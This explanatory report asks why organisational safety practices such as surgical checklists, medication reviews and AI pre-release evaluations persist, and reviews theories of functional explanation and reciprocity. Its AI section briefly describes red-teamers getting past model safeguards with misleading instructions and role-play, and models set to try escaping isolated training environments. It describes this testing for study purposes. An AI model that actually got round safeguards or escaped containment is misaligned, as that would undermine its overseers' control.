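# Why organisational safety practices persist, and how to test whether their benefits explain it

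## Safety practices and what it means for them to last

A safety practice is a recurring organisational activity whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. Surgical teams run through checklists, airlines collect incident reports, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems before releasing them. Some safety practices go on for decades and others lapse. Those that last may do so because they help their beneficiaries, meaning the people or groups that a practice makes safer, whether or not those people pay for it. Showing this requires separate evidence that the practice makes its beneficiaries safer, that people keep doing it, and that they keep doing it because of that benefit.

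### A checklist in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items on one page. Its manual (WHO, 2009) divides an operation into three phases, with checks in each. Before the anaesthetic, a coordinator (often the circulating nurse, who moves about the room during surgery) confirms the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the patient's consent. The coordinator also checks with the anaesthetist that the equipment works and that the team is ready for an allergy, a difficult airway or heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, the team pauses for a "time-out". Everyone gives their name and role, the team agrees aloud on the patient and the operation, and someone confirms that any preventive antibiotics were given within the last 60 minutes. Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles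 and reads the specimen labels aloud, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

The money involved is small. *Adopting a surgical safety checklist could save money* (2010), a decision analysis of US hospitals, estimated that the checklist costs a hospital $12,635 to set up and $11 for each use, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Checklist could save hospitals thousands*. It calculated that where at least 3 percent of operations lead to a major complication, the checklist saves money once it has prevented five such complications. In the model, a hospital with 4,000 non-cardiac operations would save $103,829 a year, or about $26 an operation, according to The Journalist's Resource. Healey and colleagues found a much larger saving when they assessed a single hospital in 2020, with $900 spent and $55,899 saved for every 100 admissions, according to the summary in *The Creation of a Pediatric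 Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*.

Checklists also take up staff time and can strain relations between colleagues. In *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*, 79 percent of the department heads who used a checklist called it reasonable and not very laborious, though anaesthetists and nurses fill in much of it. WHO warns that a coordinator who holds up an operation may irritate colleagues. The hospital and its staff therefore bear the burden of protecting the patient, who is unconscious for much of the process. The hospital also benefits if avoiding complications saves it more money than the checklist costs.

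### Testing an AI model before release

An AI model is the trained system on which a chatbot or software agent runs. Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure capability in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned.

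Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a safety practice at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2024, Newton Cheng, who ran the company's cybersecurity testing, launched a thousand copies of an AI program, each with instructions to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. His team ran thousands of such tests that October on the company's newest model.

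For misuse risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods:

- automated tests, from multiple-choice questions to tasks with many steps;
- red-teaming by experts;
- human uplift trials, which measure how well people perform a task with the model's help.

Red-teaming means playing the adversary. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) traces the method to the military, where planners simulated an enemy's tactics to find weaknesses in their own strategy, and describes its later spread to cybersecurity and business. AI red-teamers try to get past a model's safeguards. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that they usually use misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. A fixed test can only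 catch failures that somebody thought of beforehand, so red-teamers look for the rest. AI models can also be red-teamers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolated environments where it trains them.

In a release review, a company uses these results to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or delay it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and use by outsiders) and a safety review that a model must pass before moving to the next stage.

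The developer bears most of the cost of safety practices, in staff, computing and delay. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, says that Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models, is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions a review in which Anthropic's staff went back through 141,000 evaluation runs. Delay may cost more than staff and computing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays".

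The beneficiaries are more scattered than a surgeon's patients. They include the model's users, employees of organisations that a criminal might use it to hack, and people who might die in an attack someone planned with it. Many never buy anything from the developer and will never learn that a test protected them.

### Three questions

We can ask three questions about a safety practice: whether it works, whether people still carry it out, and whether they carry it out because it works. A yes to one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

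Practices that work do not always last. Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, reviewed a decade of projects meant to make organisations more productive and work more bearable, such as self-managing work groups. Many of the projects succeeded at first, but often they did not last. These were not safety practices, but there is no obvious reason why the same could not happen to safety practices.

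A safety practice can also expand while its effect remains in doubt. In September 2026 six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's reporting on the accord found researchers who doubted how much the tests reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. The companies are doing more evaluation, but whether it predicts what a model will do in the world is still an open question.

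The third question is harder because it can remain open even when the other two have good answers. Suppose the time-out prevents operations on the wrong patient at a US hospital, and every team there performs it. *The surgical time-out* notes that the Joint Commission, the main US accreditor of hospitals, lists a pause before surgery in its patient safety goals for 2024. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep the pause even if nobody on its staff has ever seen it catch a mistake. Its managers might keep it for the patients, for the accreditor, or for both, and a record of perfect compliance and falling errors would look the same in each case. The claim that the pause persists because of its benefit is a functional explanation, meaning that it explains a practice by one of the practice's effects. A good safety record is not enough to support such an explanation.

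### Persistence

A practice persists when people keep performing it over time. For planned changes in organisations, Goodman and Dean define persistence more precisely by the probability that a given stimulus prompts the act and how that probability changes over time, which makes persistence a matter of degree.

Tying an act to its stimulus makes it possible to compare practices that come up at different rates. Suppose a hospital performs 4,000 operations a year and its teams take a time-out in 3,200 of them, a response rate of 80 percent. A developer that releases three models a year and evaluates all three has a response rate of 100 percent. Raw counts would rank the hospital higher, even though the developer follows its practice more consistently.

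Counts can mislead within a single organisation too. Goodman and Dean describe a workplace that introduced conversations between outgoing and incoming shifts. At first each crew member talked to a counterpart. In the second year they talked only if there was a production problem, and later each crew sent one representative. Goodman and Dean think it would be a mistake to infer decline from the falling number of conversations, since a change in form and frequency need not mean that a practice has weakened. They admit that no general rule separates a practice that has matured from one that is fading, and recommend judging case by case. In safety work, an observer may struggle to distinguish a team that has shortened its checklist because everyone knows it by heart from one that has stopped caring.

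Persistence also differs from adoption, diffusion and effectiveness, which people often report in its place. Adoption is an organisation's first use of a practice, diffusion is the practice's spread to other organisations, and effectiveness is how much it reduces harm. WHO's statement that a majority of surgical providers around the world now use the checklist describes diffusion, as does the German survey's finding that 213 of the 234 urology departments that replied were users. Neither figure shows how long any one department has kept using the checklist, or how many tried it and gave it up. Finding that out requires going back to the same departments. Effectiveness requires different data, and the findings on the checklist conflict. Harvard Medical School's *simple surgical checklist cuts deaths 40 percent* announced the best-known result, but a later study in Ontario showed no improvement,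 as Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) acknowledges.

A practice can also persist without anyone liking it. Goodman and Dean separate public performance from private acceptance, because people will perform an act they dislike if colleagues or managers punish them for leaving it out. For example, a checklist persists if every nurse completes it, even if they all resent it.

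### The requirement, the activity and the binding result

"The hospital still has its checklist" can mean that the written rule still exists, that teams still go through the items, or that a bad answer still stops the operation. Some of these can be true when others are not.

The written requirement is the policy, law or framework that mandates the practice. Some are so loose that it is hard to say what would violate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's document that calls for red-teaming "at a relatively high frequency" without tying this to time intervals or training compute. The company could test weekly or yearly and comply equally well. Organisations can also start an activity before they have a rule for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation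 that the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a training run. The framework to codify these guidelines was still in preparation.

The activity is what people actually do. Under a national alert, British hospitals were to introduce WHO's checklist by February 2010. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* (Abdel-Rehim, Morritt and Perks, 2011) audited the records of 90 patients in one Nottingham department. Teams had performed the time-out in 30 percent of cases with the department's old form. They used the new form in every case and recorded a time-out in 80 percent, a large improvement that still left one operation in five with a form but no recorded time-out. Even a recorded time-out may have skipped items or lacked the whole team's participation. *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork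 Training* used observers in the theatre, who noted whether the team attempted the check, and then whether it covered every item with every member present and actively taking part.

The binding result is the power of a finding to change a decision. WHO explicitly gives the checklist this power by stating that the coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step. A team without a working pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, should consider postponing surgery, but may agree to go ahead to save life or limb. The checklist keeps its power when the team agrees to such an exception, but loses it if the surgeon ignores a problem the coordinator reads out and starts operating.

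At AI companies, the binding result is the least secure of the three. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards before it deploys any system that reaches its "High" level of capability. But under that framework an internal advisory group only makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI has since acted on test results to its own disadvantage. When it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, it paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).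 The results changed decisions because managers chose to act on them, and different managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could run the same tests and release the model anyway. Ren and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become a formality, with effort going into the process and little into finding real risks.

### What the reason for lasting predicts

A safety practice should weaken when its benefit stops if that benefit is what keeps it going, but a fading benefit should make little difference to a practice kept going by a legal duty, which should weaken when the duty is lifted. A regulator who wants to drop a rule needs to know which explanation is correct, and so does a hospital manager deciding whether to spend money on proving that a checklist works.

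Whether a practice lasts also depends on who benefits from it. On the earlier estimate, a checklist saves a US hospital money once it has prevented five major complications. If it prevents only three, those patients benefit but the hospital loses money. A hospital that kept the checklist for the savings would then have reason to drop it, while one that kept it for accreditation would continue. For AI developers in the United States, legal duty is so far a weak candidate for explaining why safety practices persist, since the accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, on NPR's reading, signalled no government regulation for now. The remaining candidates are the developers' own interest, their convictions and outside pressure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily reason its way into cutting testing short.

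These predictions are clear only when one support changes and the others stay the same. Savings, an accreditor's goal and long habit may all help sustain the same hospital checklist. If the checklist continues after the accreditor drops its goal, that goal may still have been enough to sustain it alone, with the savings sustaining it now.

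## Explaining a practice by its benefits

"The hospital keeps its checklist because the checklist protects patients" contains several claims. Sociologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such explanations work. Jackson (2002) writes in *Functional explanation in economics* that functional theories dominated sociology in the 1950s and early 1960s and then fell out of favour, but that social scientists have gone on making functional arguments without calling them functional.

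### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the functional argument for a safety practice has five premises:

1. The practice has a particular effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. Someone or something responds to the benefit.
4. The response helps to sustain the practice.
5. Without the benefit, the practice would have lapsed.

If all five are true, the practice persists because of its benefit. The third and fourth together describe feedback, the causal path by which a practice's effects help keep it going.

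A hypothetical hospital holds a safety review once a month. A pharmacist, a nurse and a doctor go through the medication errors that staff have reported and change the procedures that led to them. In the review's first year, errors fall from 40 a month to 25.

That fall only weakly supports premise 1. If the hospital started scanning the barcodes on drug packets in the same year, scanning could account for all of it. A better test would compare wards that have the scanners and the review with wards that have only the scanners. The review may also have other effects, such as teaching junior doctors about drug interactions or producing records that help the hospital's lawyers, but each would need its own argument.

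Premise 2 must specify which group benefits. Patients who avoid a wrong dose benefit, and so does an insurer that pays fewer claims, while the nurse loses an afternoon. The choice of group matters because an insurer can respond in ways a patient cannot.

Premise 3 is true if the hospital's director reads the error figures and renews the pharmacist's hours because of them. It could also be true without anyone noticing the benefit, if hospitals with many errors lose their contracts and close, leaving those with good reviews. It is false if the director renews the hours every year without looking at the figures. Patients who never learn of the error they escaped cannot respond, which is a serious gap if the sociologist Alvin Gouldner was right that beneficiaries have to give something back.

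A response can also do nothing to sustain the practice, in which case premise 4 is false. For example, the director might praise the review in the annual report but still give the pharmacist no time to attend it.

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the benefit. It is also too strict. Suppose an accreditor requires the review, but the director would keep it for its results anyway. The benefit is enough to sustain the review, yet premise 5 is false because the accreditor's rule would have kept the review going without the benefit. A weaker premise, that the practice would have been more likely to lapse without the benefit, handles such cases better because the accreditor might have dropped its rule. This version also fits Goodman and Dean's treatment of persistence as a matter of degree.

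Studies of effectiveness, however good, bear on the first two premises only.

### What a practice does and why it is there

Much of the confusion comes from the word "function", which people use to answer two different questions. Araújo and Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, separate them using a distinction from philosophy. A role function is what a part contributes to a larger system or to a goal, and it explains how something works. A proper function explains why the thing is there. Someone who tightens a loose screw with a knife gives the knife a role function, but people don't make knives to tighten screws.

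Claims about proper functions have the general form "X has the function F if and only if X is there because it does F." A practice's past effects can explain why it is there now. For example, errors that the review prevented in spring may have led the director to pay for the meeting in June. An error that the review prevents in June cannot explain why it met in June, because the effect would then have to come before its cause.

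Araújo and Ochoa describe two processes that can create such a history. In retention, people continue a practice because it went well before, as when a hospital renews its review after a good year. In copying, a practice spreads because those who have it do better, or seem to do better, than those who do not, as when ten other hospitals start reviews after seeing the first hospital's results.

Something can have a role function whatever its history, and which function it has depends on the observer's interests. The heart's thumping doesn't help move blood, but it has a diagnostic role for a doctor with a stethoscope. Similarly, a risk manager may see the medication review as a way to catch errors, while a medical school may see it as a way to teach. Both can be right without explaining why the review still takes place.

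The fact that the review prevents errors today therefore doesn't show that it exists because it prevents them. The hospital may have started the review after a lawsuit, to show a court that it had acted, and the review may have become useful to patients only later. Functions change like this quite often. One of Araújo and Ochoa's examples is the Young Men's Christian Association, which began with religious conversion and moved towards exercise and character building as it admitted members of other ages and religions.

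A practice can also continue after losing its proper function. If the process that once sustained it has stopped, the practice is vestigial, like the human appendix, and continues out of inertia or habit. Suppose the director used to read the error figures but a successor does not. The review may still prevent errors, so its role function is intact, but preventing errors no longer helps to keep the review going.

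The founders' intentions do not establish why a practice persists either. People make amulets to ward off ghosts, but no amulet has ever done so, so warding off ghosts cannot be why people keep making them. Araújo and Ochoa call this a "phantom function". They treat design as a source of new variants, from which some later process selects. A hospital's 2015 memo founding a review, for example, would show what the review was for at the time, but not why the hospital still holds it.

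A proper function also does not have to benefit the thing that has it, or the people one would expect it to benefit. The flattened faces of bulldogs do not help the dogs survive, and breeders selected for them because people like them. A safety review could have a similar proper function. If hospitals keep reviews because accreditors like to see them, then the proper function of the reviews is to please accreditors, even if the reviews also happen to protect patients.

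### Hidden functions and substitutes

The sociologist Robert Merton drew a different distinction, between manifest functions, which are consequences that participants intend and recognise, and latent functions, which are consequences they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. Its manifest function is to produce rain. Since the ceremony cannot do so, that purpose does not explain why the Hopi kept performing it, and Merton pointed to a latent function, strengthening the ties within the group. For the medication review, preventing errors is a manifest function. If the monthly meeting also makes pharmacists and nurses more willing to phone each other, and nobody planned or noticed this, that is a latent function.

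Merton also rejected the assumption that every part of a society is indispensable to it. Different arrangements can meet the same need, and such substitutes are functional equivalents. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel turned this into an objection to functional explanation itself. Applied to the hospital, it concerns an argument like this:

- The hospital keeps its medication errors at a tolerable level.
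- It can do so only if something catches errors.
- A monthly review would catch errors.
- Therefore the hospital has a monthly review.

The conclusion does not follow, because barcode scanners or a pharmacist on every ward would also catch errors. It follows only that the hospital has at least one of the things that would catch them. As Jackson puts it, finding an institution's function within a system does not show that the institution was necessary, because another, unobserved one might have served equally well. The philosopher Robert Cummins suggested using functions only to analyse how the whole system works, not to explain why its parts exist. In the terms above, this means keeping role functions and dropping proper functions.

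Hempel's objection weakens explanations of why a practice began more than explanations of why it continues. A hospital without any safety practice could choose among several, but one that already has a review will usually keep it unless a substitute is good enough to be worth the trouble of switching. Substitutes still complicate the evidence, though. Suppose the hospital drops a review that was working well after buying scanners that provide the same benefit. Someone who looked only at the review might conclude that benefits made no difference to the hospital, when it cared about the benefit and had found another way to get it.

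### Elster's conditions

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster set out what a valid functional explanation would have to look like. Araújo and Ochoa quote his five conditions. Let X be an institution or a pattern of behaviour, F its function, and Z the group that F serves. On Elster's account, F explains X exactly when all of the following are true:

1. X produces F.
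2. Z benefits from F.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F keeps X going by way of a causal feedback loop, and the loop runs through Z.

Elster's main charge was that social scientists usually assume the fifth condition when they ought to demonstrate it. They find that an institution has a benefit and assume that the benefit explains why the institution exists. He took much the same view in *Explaining Social Behavior* (Elster, 2007), where he writes that, with very few exceptions, the social sciences cannot rely on functional explanation. One of his examples is tipping. Customers may well monitor waiters more efficiently than the restaurant's owner could, but Elster does not believe that the norm of tipping exists for that reason. Someone who did would have to show how this efficiency leads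 tourists to tip in cities they will never visit again.

This criticism applies to a lot of reasoning about safety. For example, people might infer that incident reporting does some good because airlines have kept it for decades. Or they might start from the claim that reporting prevents crashes and infer that this is why airlines have kept it. Both arguments leave out who noticed the benefit and what they did in response.

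The medication review does not meet all of Elster's conditions. It satisfies the first two if it works, but it fails the third because the hospital set it up to prevent errors. It probably fails the fourth too, if any patients know what the review is for. The fifth is hard to meet because the loop has to pass through Z, the group that benefits. If Z is the patients, most of them never hear of the review and do nothing to maintain it. If Z is the hospital, which saves money on lawsuits, the loop may exist, but then the savings explain the review, and patients' safety explains it only insofar as it produces savings. The five premises above are more permissive because they allow someone other than the beneficiary to respond, such as a director who wants patients to be safe.

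### Benefits that people intend

Araújo and Ochoa call the requirement that benefits be unintended and unrecognised "an enormous mistake". Hardly any explanation can meet it, because recurring activities very rarely have effects that nobody involved intends or notices. They also think Merton's idea of latency was confused from the start, since he used "latent" for things that were unintended, unanticipated, unofficial or merely undisclosed. In his own study of political machines, the people who ran the machines knew quite well what they were doing. Claims about benefits that nobody recognises are also hard to disprove, which helped give functional explanation a reputation for resembling conspiracy theory.

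Their objection is sound for safety practices. Elster's conditions require a practice's benefits to be unintended, but the benefits of a checklist or a review are nearly always intended. The conditions would therefore exclude almost every functional explanation in terms of safety by definition, however strong the evidence for it.

But Elster had a reason for the restriction. If the hospital keeps its review because the director wants fewer errors, this looks like ordinary intentional explanation. Jackson shares the worry that functional explanation then becomes an offshoot of intentional explanation. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge. People may know a practice's function from the outset, they may discover it later and keep the practice for that reason, or they may never know it. In the second case, which he takes from the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, people deliberately keep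 a practice for a benefit they didn't plan.

The two kinds of explanation differ in whether a safety practice's actual benefit affects its survival. Two directors might both keep a medication review and say they do it to prevent errors. The first reads the error figures every year and would end the review if they showed no improvement. The second believes in reviews on principle and has never looked at the figures. The second director's belief explains why the review continues, and would explain it just as well if the review were useless. Only in the first case does the benefit itself help sustain the review, through the director's reading of the figures.

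Dropping Elster's third and fourth conditions therefore makes his fifth more important. Those conditions ruled out explanations based on good intentions, because nobody intended the benefit. Without them, such explanations are always available, since people can sincerely state a purpose for any safety practice, including one that does not work. The evidence has to show that the people who keep the practice going would have behaved differently had the results been worse.

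### Explaining without a known mechanism

One reply to Elster is that he asks for too much. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in his 1978 book on Marx's theory of history, argued that we can have good grounds for such an explanation before we know its mechanism. He based this on what he called consequence laws, under which, if a kind of thing would have a certain effect in a situation, that kind of thing comes about. For medication reviews, the law would be roughly that hospitals where a review would reduce errors come to have reviews and keep them, and that other hospitals do not.

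This form also avoids backwards causation, because it explains the practice by a fact about the hospital before the practice began, namely that a review there would reduce errors. People often know that one thing causes another without knowing how. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone worked out how it did so.

Even if a practice persists only where it brings benefits, something else can be causing it to persist. Suppose we survey a few hundred hospitals and find that reviews persist where they reduce errors and lapse where they do not, as the consequence law predicts. In some hospitals, staff admit their mistakes freely, which gives reviews the information they need to reduce errors. The same staff may like talking through their mistakes, so they keep attending. The law would then hold but the functional explanation would be false, because honesty would produce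 both the benefit and the persistence, and the reviews would have continued even if they had prevented no errors.

Cohen was right that we do not need every link in the chain, but we do have to rule out the common cause. If we cannot trace the feedback, we can instead change the benefit while leaving the staff as they are. The philosophers Harold Kincaid and Daniel Steel have worked on how to do this in testing functional claims. A consequence law also needs many cases, including hospitals where a review would have been useless, so one successful review at one hospital cannot support such a law.

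### Stinchcombe's loop

In 1968 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave functional explanation a definite causal structure. It has three parts: a condition that tends to stay stable, a pressure that disturbs it, and an activity that restores it. When the pressure moves the condition away from its usual level, the change increases the activity, which moves the condition back. A thermostat works the same way. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off once the room has warmed up.

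In the hospital, the stable condition is a tolerable rate of medication errors. When a shortage of nurses pushes the rate up, the alarmed director has the review meet every week. The review finds the procedures that cause the most trouble, and the rate comes down again. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that reviews should happen more often after errors increase and less often once errors are rare. A review that meets on the first Monday of every month, whatever the error rate, does not fit this pattern, so something other than this feedback loop must be keeping it going.

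According to Jackson, the evidence for a loop like this is that the system reaches the same state from different starting points and despite obstacles. This pattern can be easier to observe than the individual causes, but it weakens the explanation of any particular practice, for Hempel's reason. A hospital that always gets its errors back to a tolerable level might do it with a review one year and with scanners the next. The loop would explain why the error rate stays steady and why the hospital always has some practice that controls it, but not why that practice is a review, unless the hospital always uses the review to respond to rising errors.

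### A benefit that has never been needed

Elster, Cohen and Stinchcombe all try to explain why a practice exists or continues. In *Rational choice functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit instead argues that social scientists can legitimately explain why a pattern is robust, and need not always explain why it emerged or what has sustained it. On this view, a benefit can explain a practice's resilience through virtual selection, in which the practice has not yet been selected for its benefit but would be if it came under threat.

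Pettit illustrates the idea with a ball that rolls along a straight line between two rows of posts. If the ball never touches the posts, they do not affect its path, but they would have kept it on course if someone had knocked it. One of his social examples is a golf club member who has played for years out of habit and enjoyment. When the fees go up, the member wonders whether to leave, then remembers how useful the club has been for meeting business contacts. Pettit suggests that the member was not thinking about these contacts during those years, but that they are why the member stays despite the higher fees.

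Suppose the invented hospital has held its medication review every month for ten years. The meeting is in everyone's calendar, the director has never read the error figures, and no one has ever proposed ending it. Premise 3 is then false, because nobody has responded to the benefit, and Elster's fifth condition fails too. The review has lasted out of habit. Pettit can still hold that the benefit makes the review resilient, provided that if the finance office proposed abolishing it, someone with the power to save it would look at the results and find them clear enough to show the benefit. It must also be true that the hospital would drop the review if the results were poor. Otherwise, the review is resilient for some other reason, such as the director's dislike of conflict.

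Ten years without a threat to the review are no evidence that its benefits would protect it. If no budget cut comes, a review that would end at the first cut has the same record as one that would survive ten. The best place to look for evidence is the hospital's treatment of similar practices. If it has reconsidered six other meetings in the last few years, keeping the three with good results and dropping the three without, that is a fair reason to expect it to treat the review the same way. If it instead kept the three whose chairs complained loudest, the review's benefits probably offer little protection.

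Resilience also depends on the threat. If a finance office asks for evidence that the pharmacist's review works, the review's benefit can affect whether it survives. But the review may end without anyone having considered whether it worked if a new director moves the pharmacist to another site.

Pettit also uses this idea to explain how self-interest keeps people's behaviour in line. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) criticises that explanation. Hindriks suspects that self-interest was at work from the beginning in Pettit's examples, since people who join golf clubs commonly compare fees. He thinks that rules and self-interest often motivate people together, whereas Pettit has one take over from the other. He also finds it unclear when self-interest would disrupt a pattern and when it would restore it. Hindriks does not direct these points at Pettit's defence of functional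 explanation, but similar questions arise for the hospital. The pharmacist may have gone to the review for ten years partly from habit and partly because it plainly helped, in which case the benefit was a motive all along and not only a backup. And if the results turn out to show little benefit, examining them closely could end the review instead of saving it.

Pettit's idea of virtual selection is useful mainly for prediction. Someone who wants to know whether a review will survive the next round of cuts needs to know what would happen if it were threatened, and its history may not help much. But virtual selection cannot show that safety practices have lasted because of their benefits, since it applies even where the benefits have so far made no difference.

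### The dispute over cooperative benefits

A more ambitious version of functional explanation, now under dispute, covers institutions in general, from money to marriage. In *The functions of institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2019) argue that institutions exist and persist because they generate cooperative benefits. They call this an etiological function, which this report treats as the same as a proper function. They distinguish it from an institution's teleological function, which is the value it secures and that people use to judge or redesign it. For example, an institution can deliver cooperative benefits and still be unfair.

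Their theory draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, often meet at a crossroads. If Ann always goes first, they avoid accidents but the arrangement favours Ann. If each tosses a coin, the arrangement is fair, but half the time they crash or, presumably, both wait. A traffic light lets them follow a better rule, which is to stop on red and go on green. Once both follow it, neither can do better by breaking it alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The rule reinforces itself because its benefit gives each driver a reason to keep following it. Hindriks and Guala do not think that the participants need to have this benefit in mind. They admit that they have no general account of how institutions begin, and that they often begin haphazardly.

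Larue (2025) makes three objections in *Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions*. The first is that the theory cannot predict which institution will emerge. Driving on the left and driving on the right both solve the problem of traffic, and so would driving on the right on weekdays and on the left at weekends. The theory doesn't explain why Sweden drives on the right and Britain on the left. This is Hempel's problem of functional equivalents again, and it mostly concerns how institutions originate.

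The second objection, about persistence, is more serious. Larue argues that cooperative benefits are too general to explain why some institutions last while others fade. A bad legal system still solves coordination problems that people would have without any legal system. Even slavery, in this narrow sense, produced cooperative benefits. If every institution has these benefits, and the benefits make institutions persist, no institution should die out. Hindriks and Guala could answer that they want to explain only why there are laws at all, but Larue thinks this would make the theory uninteresting, because we want to know why we have these laws and not others.

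Every safety review probably helps staff to work together on safety, including those that hospitals have abandoned. A benefit like this can explain why one review lasted and another lapsed only if the first review provided more of it, or if someone responded to it in one hospital and not in the other.

The theory's use of incentives partly defends it. An equilibrium lasts only while nobody gains by leaving it, so institutions can collapse when circumstances change what people stand to gain. But then each participant's incentives explain why the institution persists, and these can differ from the benefit to the group. A driver who ignores the rule of the road risks a crash within minutes, whereas a pharmacist who skips the medication review saves an afternoon and the patients bear the risk. Everyone is better off if all attend, yet each has a reason to stay away. As Hindriks explains, a large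 enough penalty can make it in each person's interest to conform. If the hospital reprimands absentees, the pharmacist attends to avoid a reprimand. Whether patient safety sustains the review then depends on why the hospital issues reprimands, and on whether it would stop issuing them if the review stopped working.

Larue's third objection is that Hindriks and Guala give no historical evidence of a feedback loop. A model can show that benefits could sustain an institution, but other explanations are equally plausible. He compares their theory with evolutionary biology, where natural selection supplies the feedback and biologists have gathered an enormous amount of evidence for it. Researchers who study institutions have at best a few centuries of change to work with, and can rarely watch competing institutions succeed or fail according to how well they suit their circumstances.

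Larue leaves room for functional explanation, since he accepts that incentives could supply the loop. But he also takes seriously the philosopher John Searle's point that people keep promises, pay taxes and obey speed limits on empty roads even when they have nothing to gain. Choosing between these accounts requires evidence about why people stick to particular institutions, and Larue doubts that the evidence will support the same account every time.

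## Reciprocity: what beneficiaries must give back

Larue's complaint about a missing feedback loop is much the same as one Alvin Gouldner made in 1959 and 1960 about the functional theories of his day. Gouldner proposed that the loop is usually an exchange, and that a practice lasts when the people who benefit from it give something back to those who keep it going. This idea is hard to apply to safety practices, because the people they protect are often strangers to those who maintain them.

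### Gouldner's two conditions

Gouldner's own example was the political machine, a party organisation that ran an American city by trading jobs and favours for support. Machines often broke the law and offended public morals, yet they kept operating. Merton explained this by the useful things they did that no other institution was doing adequately, such as finding work for poor immigrants. Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish translation of his paper "The Norm of Reciprocity", objects that this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out what the immigrants gave back, such as the votes that put the machine's candidates into office. These repayments were already well known as "corruption".

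Call the practice A and the group it benefits B. Gouldner argues that A's benefit to B helps to explain why A persists only if two further things are true:

1. B gives something back to A.
2. B's return depends on A's continuing to benefit B.

Gouldner's second condition is that support must be contingent, meaning that people would withdraw their money, access, legitimacy or labour if the benefit ended. If a family votes for the political machine only because it always has, it would keep doing so after the machine stopped finding jobs, so the machine's services do not explain the family's support.

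Suppose a factory spends $30,000 a year on weekly inspections of the guards on its machines. Workers notice that they are safer, and three fewer of them quit each year. Replacing a worker costs $12,000, so the factory saves $36,000. If those three would have left without the inspections, their staying is a contingent return and gives the owner a reason to continue the inspections. If they stayed because of a pay rise, the owner still saves $36,000, but not because of the inspections.

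Like Elster's feedback condition, Gouldner's two conditions require the response to pass through the beneficiaries, but the return need not be direct. In *Criteria for Systems Models and Their Application to a Sociological Theory*, a doctoral thesis that analyses Gouldner's 1959 essay, Andrew (1961) notes that Gouldner allowed A to benefit B, B to benefit C, and C to benefit A. For example, a hospital's checklist may spare patients from complications, which saves their insurer money, and the insurer may then pay the hospital more, even though the patients themselves have given the hospital nothing in return.

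Andrew also objects that Gouldner writes as if the parts of a social system had needs of their own. She has a point, since a checklist cannot receive anything. So when we apply Gouldner's conditions to safety, A has to mean the people who run and pay for the practice.

### Power and alternatives

Gouldner thought that whether A keeps benefiting B depends on what B gives back, how much power B has over A, and where else each could get what the other provides.

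A powerful beneficiary can force others to benefit it while giving little or nothing back. For example, an oil company might require a small drilling contractor to hold daily safety meetings without paying more for the work. The contractor complies because it has no other client. Gouldner expects such an arrangement to be less stable than one in which people provide the service because of what they get in return. If the contractor found other clients, it might well drop the meetings.

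A practice that works can also weaken when whoever pays for it can get the same return without it. In the factory example, suppose the only other employer in town closes. Workers now stay whether or not anyone inspects the guards, so the $36,000 no longer depends on the inspections. The inspections prevent as many injuries as before, but the owner has lost the financial reason to pay for them.

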